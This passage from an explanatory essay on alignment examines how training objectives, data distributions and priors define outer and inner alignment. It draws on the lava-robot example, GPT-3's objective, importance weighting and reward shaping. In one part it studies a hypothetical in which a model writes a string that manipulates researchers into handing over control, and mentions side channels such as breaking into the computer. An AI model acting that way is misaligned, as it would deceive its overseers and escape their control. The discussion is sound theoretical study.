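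The objection does not apply if each input has one correct label, every input appears in the pool, and the model can represent the rule that assigns the labels. A model that follows the rule then has zero loss on every example, so changing the proportions cannot make another model better. The objection also does not apply if the labels are equally uncertain everywhere. If the scan had meant cancer in 60% of cases at both hospitals, every mix would give 60%.

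Wentworth doubted that real learners meet the condition about representation, because they treat many different inputs as the same. For example, a network might be unable to tell apart two scans, one that always means cancer and one that never does. If the cancerous scan accounts for 30% of the pair's appearances in training and 60% in deployment, the arithmetic is the same as before, even though each scan has a single correct label.

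Wentworth concluded that Hubinger's idealisation leaves out everything that makes generalisation a problem in practice. Hubinger replied that this was intentional, because he wanted his definition to remove generalisation issues. Wentworth responded that a definition should separate these issues from others when they occur, and that Hubinger's worked only in cases without them.

Wentworth is right about the pooled version of the definition. With a training share of 98%, an error that comes from a difference between hospitals counts as a fault in the loss function. But he had also suggested repairing the definition by evaluating the optimal models on the deployment distribution. There, 60% of cases with this scan are cancer, so the best answer is "cancer" however the developers collected their data. Hubinger had already chosen the deployment environment for reinforcement learning, and the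 repaired definition leaves out the training data, as he wanted. But it no longer depends on the objective alone, because it also needs a deployment distribution, which designers rarely know in advance.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that a model can minimise the average loss exactly, with no error from limited data or poor optimisation, and still violate an important requirement. This can happen if the distribution gives too little weight to the situations in which the requirement matters. They describe a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road many paths are reasonable, and a model that predicts them slightly better gains a little on very many examples. A model that assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare hazard loses something on very few examples. The more dangerous model can therefore have the lower average loss.

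Hubinger could reply that an optimal imitator would match human drivers both on wide roads and near hazards, so the trade-off arises only for imperfect models. That is correct if the model can represent the best behaviour everywhere, which Wentworth doubted.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to keep the requirements apart. Each one has its own loss $\ell$, its own distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The aim is a model $h$ that is unlikely to violate a requirement drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over requirements:

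$$\text{minimise}\quad\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big]$$

Then better imitation on wide roads can't make up for failing the hazard requirement, no matter how rare hazards are on real roads. The designer still has to choose distributions, including $\mathcal{T}$, and how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people want is still an open question.

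### What GPT-3 was trained to do

Even a designer who knows the deployment distribution may find that the objective gives no score to some of the inputs in it. The alignment researcher Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in November 2021 by asking what exactly the training objective of GPT-3 was. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 after training it to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it from the internet. Kokotajlo offered four readings:

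- Predict the next word.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical of the internet in 2019.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the training dataset, with the weights the developers used.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from only those passages that GPT-3 happened to see, weighted to match what it saw.

The readings agree well enough in training but differ on new prompts. For example, a prompt might be the opening line of a news story about an election in 2026. Under plain next-word prediction, the best continuation is whatever the story really said. If the text is supposed to be typical of 2019, the line probably comes from fiction or speculation, so the best continuation is different. The two readings that refer to the dataset define no best continuation, because the line is not in the dataset.

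Kokotajlo thought the dataset readings were closest to what the developers had done, but these readings make inner misalignment impossible by definition. An inner alignment failure would require GPT-3 to do worse on its training objective in deployment than in training. If the objective is undefined outside the dataset, nothing GPT-3 does with a new prompt can count as worse.

One commenter accepted the dataset reading and its consequence. There is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never saw, although one can ask what signal it *would* have received. The commenter added that "the training data" means what the model saw, so the last two readings were the same. Kokotajlo agreed that this was what he had meant. Hubinger thought his old terms fitted GPT-3 badly and that developers should ask for a "training story", an account of what model they want and why training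 would produce it.

Kokotajlo was reluctant to give up the old terms. He suggested admitting that the objective is ambiguous, listing the reasonable readings, and worrying about models misaligned with all of them. He thought the ambiguity strengthened the case for worry. If someone expects a model to pursue whatever its developers trained it for, one can ask which reading it will pursue and why it could not pursue another.

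This rule is workable for inner alignment, but it settles questions of outer alignment only where all the readings agree. Plain next-word prediction also leaves some cases unsettled, because a prompt that a user has just typed has no next word to compare with the model's answer.

### Where the correct answers come from

Whether a new input has a correct answer depends on who or what supplies the answers. Lukas Finnveden, in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, took up this problem while arguing that certain worries about the prior belong to inner alignment. He accepted Hubinger's footnote but found it surprisingly hard to make rigorous. To define optimal performance, he wrote, "we need both a loss function and a distribution of data". He distinguished four kinds of labelling:

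- **Mechanistic labelling.** A program checks the result, as it can in chess. Finnveden regards optimal performance as unambiguous here.
- **Real-world labelling.** The world eventually supplies the answer, as when a model predicts what a camera will record. One can define optimal performance as whatever earns the best reward.
- **Human labelling.** People supply answers during training but usually not afterwards. One can define the correct answer to a new input as what the labeller would have said about it.
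- **Unlabelled data.** The model learns the distribution of a large pile of existing material, as GPT-3 did, and people then often use it for something quite different.

Mechanistic labelling is the best case for an objective-only definition. In a similar example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker checks whether the proof is valid, so the test for success is the same as the goal. In chess, some dependence on the data remains because a player's win rate depends on the opponents.

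With real-world labelling, a model's predictions can change the answers. If people act on the predictions, the model might get the lowest loss by making predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable. Finnveden counts this as a possible outer alignment failure.

Human labelling differs from unlabelled data, even though people also wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from, because one can imagine changing the question a labeller is asked while the rest of the world stays the same. In the notation of causal inference, a model trained on the labels should learn $p(y\mid do(x))$, the probability of the answer $y$ if someone sets the input to $x$. GPT-3 instead has to learn $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one has come across $x$. Given a prompt in which a writer introduces himself as Lukas, it has to work out what sort of person would write this, and where, and predict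 accordingly. If GPT-3 treated the prompt as set from outside, it would have to guess what a random person would write on learning that they had just typed those words, which Finnveden thought would be very strange.

For unlabelled data, a designer needs a probability for every text that could come up, including the vast majority that nobody has written. Finnveden considered three ways to get these probabilities. The first is to start from a universal prior, a very general distribution over possible worlds, and update it on the training text, but he thought almost nothing would then be outer aligned. The second is to use how humans would generalise if they became very good at predicting the text, but the definition also has to apply to systems far better than humans.

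Finnveden's remaining option uses quantum randomness. It starts with all the ways history could have gone since some point in the past and keeps only those in which, by 2020, someone has trained a model with GPT-3's architecture on GPT-3's data. In most of these histories, the researchers will have held back some text for testing, and the distribution consists of the held-back text from all these histories. Finnveden thought this was mostly well defined, but he was wary of how contrived it was. A commenter objected that it would require a theory of quantum gravity.

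Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that he did not like definitions based on optimal performance. He pointed to the choice of distribution as a hard question, though he did not think it mattered much for Finnveden's main argument.

Their discussion also exposed a problem with the phrase "every input that the model encounters", because a model can influence what it encounters. Suppose that researchers read GPT-3's outputs, and that some string of words would drive them mad and lead them to hand over control of the world. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss over all of history, the optimal model might write the string and then feed itself easy questions. If it means making the correct prediction each time, the model can't write the string without getting something wrong. Finnveden preferred the second definition because he believed that supervised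 learning selects for this. Shah thought he probably agreed for ordinary gradient descent, but he expected that the opposite could happen if developers also tuned the training settings in an outer loop.

Both cases use the same text and the same loss for each word. They differ in how the losses are added up, which the loss function for a single prediction does not determine. Finnveden's answer also depends on ignoring side channels, such as breaking into the computer. He ignored them deliberately, because otherwise any model with powerful side channels would count as outer misaligned, even if it had no incentive to use them for harm. Hubinger had instead counted every channel as output.

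### The robot and the lava

Shah had argued earlier, in the exchange with Hubinger and Wentworth, that the infinite data can't come from the training distribution alone. He took his example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass. Once deployed, the robot meets lava. The perception system gives the lava a meaningless classification, so the reward for driving over it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

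In Shah's version, the reward for lava is +100. If the infinite data come only from the training distribution, they contain no lava, and an optimal policy does what Alice wants on those data. The reward is then outer aligned. A robot that walks through lava whenever it can gets a very high reward, so it is also inner aligned in the wide sense that Hubinger was using, even though it burns.

Extending the limit to all possible distributions would solve this, but Shah did not like that either, because anyone defending a method for outer alignment would then have to reason about every situation that could come up. He preferred to define outer alignment by behaviour on the training distribution, which is easier to check, and to ask separately whether the trained policy behaves well in deployment. The +100 reward is outer aligned under his definition too, but the lava-walking robot fails the deployment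 test because Shah judges its behaviour by what people want and not by the reward.

The verdicts on the lava reward and the MRI scan depend on how "infinite data" is read. Each verdict in the table is based only on what policies do on the inputs that the reading covers.

| What the infinite data cover | Reward of +100 for lava | Best answer for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | Outer aligned | No cancer |
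| Training and deployment, pooled | Not outer aligned if lava occurs in deployment | Depends on the mix |
| Deployment distribution | Not outer aligned if lava occurs there | Cancer |
| Every possible input, with no frequencies | Not outer aligned | Undetermined |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot itself to cope with a faulty reward. They have it treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many grass or lava cells a path crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w$ a guess at the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts of a robot that pursues $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$. The probability of the guess is

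$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\beta$ expresses how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be, $P(w)$ is its prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and for all the alternative rewards. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$, so the robot learns nothing about lava from the lava weight Alice wrote, and only the prior can favour one weight over another. Similarly, a robot trained behind red doors would treat $R_{\text{exit}}$ and $R_{\text{red}}$ as equally likely, apart from any difference in the prior, whichever one the designer wrote.

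This result is awkward for an objective-only definition, which applies the written reward to situations its author never considered. A defender can answer that the reward does assign lava a value, and that because the value is wrong, the reward is correctly called "outer misaligned". This answer works when the reward is a formula that returns a value for any input. It is less convincing when someone would first have to invent the value, as with most of the prompts people give GPT-3.

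If the robot maximised the average over the possible rewards, it would ignore how much they differ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst reward in a sample. If the sampled weights for lava were −10, 0 and +10, for instance, it would count each lava cell as −10 and drive round. They tested this in a grid world whose training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test map was 5% lava. Robots that drew inferences from the reward hit lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only a list of 50 numbers for each cell. The task was much harder for all the methods when Alice defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

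In another test, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training. In the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the inferring robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. This test resembles the red-door maze, except that the inferring robot considers both interpretations and chooses an action that suits either.

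A robot that plans for the worst is too cautious, because it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also depends on a prior that gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. Alice would then extend her objective to cover lava after the robot had found some.

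## When changing the objective and changing the data come to the same thing

The objective-only definition needs a clear line between the objective and the data. But a designer can often change either one and get exactly the same training scores for every model. Both changes then have the same effect on the learner, so it is hard to see why only one should matter for outer alignment.

### Changing the labels

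Suppose a dataset contains photographs with the label 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the designer decides that the network should output 1 for cats instead. She can leave the dataset alone and have the loss function compare the output with $1-y$ instead of the label $y$. Or she can keep the loss function and swap the labels in the dataset. More generally, let $T$ be any rule that turns a recorded example into a new target, and let $\mathcal{D}_T$ be the data distribution after someone has replaced each label $y$ with $T(x,y)$. Then for every model $h$

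$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h(x),T(x,y))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y')\sim\mathcal{D}_T}\big[\ell(h(x),y')\big]$$

The two sides match on each example as well as on average, so otherwise identical runs end in the same network, as they do with the two rewards in the red-door maze.

Human raters sometimes prefer convincing wrong answers. Jacob Hilton treated this as a problem of data quality, but it can also be described as a problem with the objective. If raters mark an answer "correct" whenever it convinces them, we can say the network is trained on the right objective, correctness, with some wrong labels, or on the wrong objective, convincingness, with no wrong labels. The network receives the same numbers under both descriptions.

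Some changes to a loss function can't be reproduced exactly by changing the labels, even when relabelling gives the same best answer. Suppose an input has the labels 0, 0 and 3 in three examples. The mean, 1, minimises squared error, and the median, 0, minimises absolute error. A designer who must use squared error can get the answer 0 by changing every label to 0, but the scores of the other answers will not match. The answers 1 and −1 then have the same loss, whereas under absolute error on the original labels, 1 has a lower loss than −1.

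### Changing the weights

A designer can also change how much each example counts. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input in training and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training input by $q(x)/p(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h,x)\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h,x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(h,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ell(h,x)]$$

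The training probability cancels, so the weighted loss on the training distribution equals the plain loss on the deployment distribution. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the use of these weights against distribution shift to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira on covariate shift, where the frequencies of the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

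For example, suppose that 90% of training inputs are of type A and 10% are of type B, while in deployment 30% are A and 70% are B. The right answer is 0 for A and 1 for B, but the learner is so simple that it must give one answer to everything. The weights are $0.3/0.9=1/3$ for A and $0.7/0.1=7$ for B. With a loss of 1 for each error, the average losses are:

| Answer to every input | Training mix, plain loss | Training mix, weighted loss | Deployment mix, plain loss |
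|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Plain training picks 0, which is wrong for 70% of the inputs in deployment. With the weights, the learner picks 1. The designer could have got the same result by changing the data and leaving the loss unchanged. If she had 100 training examples, 90 A's and 10 B's, she could keep a third of the A's and include seven copies of each B, which gives 30 A's and 70 B's.

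If the weight can also depend on the label, the method works for Wentworth's MRI example too. Weighting the cancer cases by 2 and the others by 4/7 raises the share with cancer from 30%, as in training, to 60%, as in deployment.

In practice the designer has to know or estimate the deployment distribution, and Kimura and Hino note that estimates of the ratio get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. In small samples, a few examples with large weights can also dominate the weighted loss and make it unstable. A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which makes the weights less extreme but biases the estimate. In the example above, a power of one half gives weights of about 0.58 and 2.65, and the learner goes back to answering 0. It switches to 1 only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.72. A designer who softens the weights for stability is in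 effect training for a distribution somewhere between the two, which may be the wrong one to train for.

### The same ambiguity in decision theory

Decision theorists have a similar problem when they try to infer what people believe from what they choose. In the framework that Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a person who chooses consistently acts as if maximising expected utility. Each possible state of the world $s$ has a probability $p(s)$, and each outcome has a utility. If the utility $u$ of an outcome may also depend on the state, the probabilities are no longer fixed. Write $a(s)$ for the outcome of an action $a$ in state $s$. For any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are above zero in every state,

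$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a(s))=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,a(s))\right]$$

The term in brackets is another state-dependent utility, so we can infer only the product of probability and utility from someone's choices. Suppose someone will pay the same for a ticket that wins £1 if it rains as for one that wins £1 if it stays dry. They may think rain has a 50% chance and value money equally in both cases. Or they may think rain has a 25% chance and value money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because they would need a taxi.

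Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), dropped this assumption and used extra information to separate probabilities from utilities. They also considered what a person would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities.

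Probability corresponds to the training distribution, and utility to the objective. The parallel is imperfect because someone watching the ticket buyer sees only choices, whereas a designer has the loss function and the dataset in separate files and knows why she wrote each. The mathematics therefore shows only that the difference between objective and data doesn't appear in the training scores, not that there is no difference. An outsider who wanted to know which part the designer got wrong could do what Karni and his co-authors did, and ask what she would want if B's made up 70% of the inputs.

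### Inputs that never occur in training

If the ticket buyer is certain that it won't rain, we can't infer from their choices what money is worth to them in the rain. Importance weighting is limited in the same way, because it requires every input that can occur in deployment to have a nonzero probability in training. Where the training probability $p(x)$ is zero and the deployment probability $q(x)$ is not, the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined, and there is no training example to weight. The red-door maze doesn't meet this requirement, since blue doors never appear in training, so the learner can't learn anything about them no matter how the designer weights the red-door mazes.

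A very small probability is almost as bad as zero. If one training input in 10,000 were of type B, the weight would be 7,000, but a dataset of 1,000 examples would probably contain no B.

Methods that prepare for the worst case have the same limit. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) discusses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the distribution on which it performs worst, within some distance of the training distribution. The method only covers distributions that give zero probability to anything that has zero probability in training. On a finite dataset, it only reweights the existing examples.

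A commenter on *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* describes an extreme case of the limit, in which every training input has a 0 on it and every deployment input has a 1. The commenter called this an outer failure because it amounts to replacing "Be aligned." with "Be aligned during training."

The commenter is right about the training scores. A reward for aligned behaviour gives the same training scores as one that matches it when the mark is 0 and is zero when the mark is 1, just as the two maze rewards give the same scores as each other. The marks also leave the two distributions with no inputs in common, so reweighting the training data can no longer correct even for a difference in frequencies.

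The network may still behave well when it sees a 1. A simple model might output $w\cdot x+v\,b$, where $b$ is the mark and $w$ and $v$ are parameters. In training $b$ is always 0, so $v$ doesn't affect the loss and gradient descent never changes it. If $v$ starts at 0, the model behaves in deployment as if nobody had added the marks. If $v$ starts at 5, the model adds 5 to every output in deployment. The data doesn't affect which of these happens. That depends entirely on the starting value of $v$, which is part of the prior, or on a penalty for large parameters, which would pull $v$ to zero.

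So the comment proves that a policy can be optimal for the reward and the training data without being aligned in deployment, but it leaves open whether the learned policy would be aligned anyway. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether every optimal policy has to be aligned, as Wentworth required. The designer could also remove the problem without changing the reward, either by setting the mark at random on the training inputs, so that both values occur, or by deleting it before the inputs reach the network.

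Real deployment inputs often carry something like a mark, such as a date later than any in the training data. But most gaps in the support are probably less troublesome than the bare definition suggests. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares some of them to lakes, with training data as the surrounding land. A network that has seen forks with three tines and with five, but never four, will recognise a four-tined fork if it has learned that a fork is something with tines and a handle. The post recommends training on a wider range of situations to shrink these gaps, but says it is unclear how much this would help.

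### Learners that fit every example

In the example with A's and B's, the weights mattered because the learner had to give the same answer for every input. If it can tell the two types apart, the same model is best under any positive weights, and Wentworth's objection about proportions does not apply. Similarly, for models that predict probabilities, Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that predicting the true probability of each label gives the lowest expected log loss on every input.

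*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) starts from the observation that neural networks are often flexible enough to fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each, and gave the two classes relative weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had this effect. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Agreement was slightly lower, at 78%, among networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, but the 82% figure used a majority vote of nine networks for each weight, which tends to raise agreement.

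The weights still made little difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too. They added this test because one might expect weights not to matter when the labels are correct, since a photograph of a cat shows a cat however often it comes up.

When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the training images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo this. This is their most relevant result for the definition of outer alignment. Changing the data by removing four fifths of the dogs leads to a different network than changing the objective by giving each dog one fifth of its weight, even though the two are equivalent by the equation above. The equation is about averages over a distribution, but the network trains on a finite set of examples.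 With lower weights, it still has to fit all 5,000 dogs, and a flexible network eventually does, whereas after the removal it has only 1,000 to fit.

Later theory explains why the effect of the importance weights fades. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, connected this to gradient descent's implicit tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. Zhai and colleagues gave a simple proof for linear models with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, so the total change is also such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all the labels. The importance weights affect the path the parameters take during training, but if the training error goes to zero, the parameters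 reach the same final values whatever the weights are.

They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain training, importance weighting and a form of robust optimisation all reached the same parameters. They also proved that for sufficiently wide networks, under some conditions on the weights and the training procedure, weighting barely changes the predictions. A penalty on the parameters alters this result only if it makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

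Re-weighting the loss can make a difference if training stops before the network fits all the data. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the plain loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With the re-weighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, re-weighting makes the network learn the distinctions at about the same speed but doesn't change the end state.

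Many developers do stop early. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights its classifications took over 100 passes to settle. The weights can also keep their influence when a model is too small to fit everything, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models were less sensitive to them than smaller ones. Weights should also keep their influence on tasks where zero loss is impossible. A language model trained on the same opening words with different continuations has to divide its probability among the continuations, and changing the weights on those continuations will change the best division.

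Relabelling doesn't have this problem, because a network flexible enough to ignore the weights will fit whatever labels it gets. Swapped labels therefore have their full effect.

### When actions change what comes next

So far the inputs have come from a distribution that the model can't affect. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions partly determine which inputs it receives next, so the counterpart of the training data includes the dynamics of the environment. These are the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. A change in the dynamics is harder to express as a change in the reward.

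An agent chooses between a left and a right door and ends up in a workshop or a storeroom. It earns a reward of 1 if it presses a button in the workshop. In training, each door leads to each room half the time. In deployment, the left door leads to the workshop 90% of the time and the right door 10% of the time.

| Plan | Average reward in training | Average reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, press in the workshop | 0.5 | 0.9 |
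| Right door, press in the workshop | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Left door, never press | 0 | 0 |
| Right door, never press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the reward at each step can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, as is standard. Then no change to the reward can make the training environment give the scores in the last column, or even rank the four plans in the same order. In training, the choice of door has no effect on which room comes next, so any reward for choosing the left door adds the same amount to an agent's score whether or not the agent will press the button. In deployment, choosing the left door adds 0.8 to the score of an agent that will press the button and nothing to the score of one that won't.

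Importance weighting still works if the reward can depend on the agent's history. The designer multiplies the reward for each complete run by the ratio of the run's probability in deployment to its probability in training. Here, pressing the button gets a reward of 1.8 after the left door and 0.2 after the right door. The average rewards in training are then 0.9 and 0.1, as required, but the agent gets different rewards for the same action in the same room.

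The designer's task is easier if she cares only about the best plan. She can penalize the agent by 0.8 for choosing the right door and by 1 for not pressing the button in the workshop, so that the best plan in training is also the best plan in deployment. The same method works in any finite environment if she penalizes each action by how much worse it is than the best one. But to find the penalties she first has to solve the deployment problem, and once she has done that she hardly needs to train the agent.

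A related question is which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment where this went badly wrong. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

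Ng and colleagues avoid this by giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. Over a long run, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels with what it loses on leaving. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and this is the same for every policy. The extra rewards therefore can't change which policy is best, although they can change how quickly the agent finds it. (They can also do the work of a prior, since Wiewiora (2011) proved that they have the same effect on some learners as different starting estimates.) Apart from rescaling the reward, Ng and colleagues proved, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless one knows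 something more about the environment.

A designer who does know the dynamics can make other harmless changes, but they may stop being harmless when the dynamics change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses one kind, in which the reward for each possible result of an action changes but the average stays the same. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, each with a reward of 1. Changing the rewards to 3 and −1 keeps the average at 1. But if the first result becomes 90% likely in deployment, the original reward still averages 1 and the altered one averages 2.6.

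The difference can be arbitrarily large. With payments of −125.25 and 127.25, the average is 1 in training and −100 in deployment. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is possible for every action whose results have different probabilities in the two environments. They studied systems that learn a reward from data, such as human demonstrations. If the data depend on the reward only through these averages, even unlimited data from the training environment barely constrain what the learned reward will favour in deployment.

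The learner can't correct for the change because it has only the averages. A designer who knew the new probabilities and the payment for each result could correct for it. Both results occur in training here, so the problem isn't a lack of support in the training data.

### Who is to blame for a failure

If the one-answer learner fails in deployment, we can blame the loss for giving B's too little weight or the data for containing too few of them. Both explanations fit the same training scores, so choosing between them is a matter of convention. This supports Wentworth's position, because someone who counts the weight of 7 as part of the objective has no obvious reason to exclude from it a dataset with seven times as many B's.

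Defenders of the objective-only definition can still give a practical reason for keeping the objective and the data separate. The weights of 1/3 and 7 are right only for one pair of training and deployment distributions. Suppose the system later faces 80% A's and 20% B's, and the developers collect new training data in those proportions. With the plain loss, the learner answers 0 and is wrong 20% of the time. With the old weights, answering 0 gives a weighted loss of $0.2\times7=1.4$ and answering 1 gives only $0.8/3\approx0.27$, so the learner answers 1 and is wrong 80% of the time. A designer who puts the correction in the data can reuse her loss function without having to remember why it contains weights.

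The equivalence does not support Wentworth's claim about failures in entirely new situations. A designer can't turn red-door mazes into blue-door mazes by reweighting them, so the red-seeker's failure is not equivalent to a fault in the weights. To call it an outer alignment failure, Wentworth has to rely on his separate requirement that every optimal policy be aligned. The equivalence doesn't help his opponents either, because $R_{\text{exit}}$ and $R_{\text{red}}$ differ only in mazes that have zero probability under the training data.

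## The prior as part of the specification

Red-door mazes can't distinguish an agent that seeks the exit from one that seeks red, however a designer weights or labels them, so the learner's prior determines which agent a training run produces. In the discussion of Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth went beyond the data-inclusive definition and wrote that the objective, the data and the prior "all have to be treated as a unit", partly because a change in one can have the same effect as a change in another. For the prior, one can prove this in two common settings.

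### Penalties and priors

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model $h$ given the data $D$ is proportional to $P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows that the most probable model is

$$h^*=\arg\min_h\big[-\log P(D\mid h)-\log P(h)\big]$$

The first term is an ordinary training loss. For a model that assigns probabilities to labels, this term is the log loss summed over the examples. The second term is large for models with low prior probability. So a designer who minimises the log loss plus a penalty $R(h)$ is looking for the most probable model given the examples, under a prior proportional to $e^{-R(h)}$. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, as is common, the prior for each parameter is a bell curve centred on zero. One can count the penalty as part of the objective, because the optimiser minimises it along with the loss, or as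 part of the prior, because it expresses a preference that doesn't depend on the examples.

The way a penalty scales with the dataset gives some reason to treat it either as a prior belief or as part of the objective. A summed loss grows with the number of examples and a prior doesn't, so the prior should matter less as data accumulates. But developers often average the loss over the $n$ examples and add a penalty $\lambda R(h)$ with $\lambda$ fixed. This amounts to a prior proportional to $e^{-n\lambda R(h)}$, which gets stronger as the dataset grows. Beliefs held before seeing the data shouldn't depend on how much data there will be, so this kind of penalty is easier to defend as part of the objective than as a prior belief.

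The prior can also stand in for data. Because the two maze agents fit every red-door maze equally well, no number of such mazes changes the odds between them. If the learner's prior makes the red-seeker 1,000 times as probable as the exit-seeker, those odds stay the same. Suppose the designers then add blue-door mazes, each ten times as probable under the exit-seeker as under the red-seeker. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the exit-seeker's odds by ten, so three make the odds even and a fourth makes the exit-seeker ten times as probable. A learner whose prior favoured the exit-seeker by ten to one would have the same odds without any blue-door mazes. If a learner's prior for the exit-seeker is zero, no number of blue-door mazes can raise it.

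### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers who train a language model with rewards usually begin with a model that already writes fluent text, and they penalise the new model for drifting away from it. Write $\pi_0$ for this reference model, $r(y)$ for the reward of an answer $y$ to some fixed prompt, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The new model $\pi$ should maximise

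$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. One adds a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

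$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory work from the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

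Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and $\beta=1$. One designer uses a reference model that gives A 80% of the time, and rewards only B. Another uses a reference model that gives each answer half the time, and gives both answers a small reward.

| Designer | Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.595 |
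| First | B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.405 |
| Second | A | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.800 | 0.595 |
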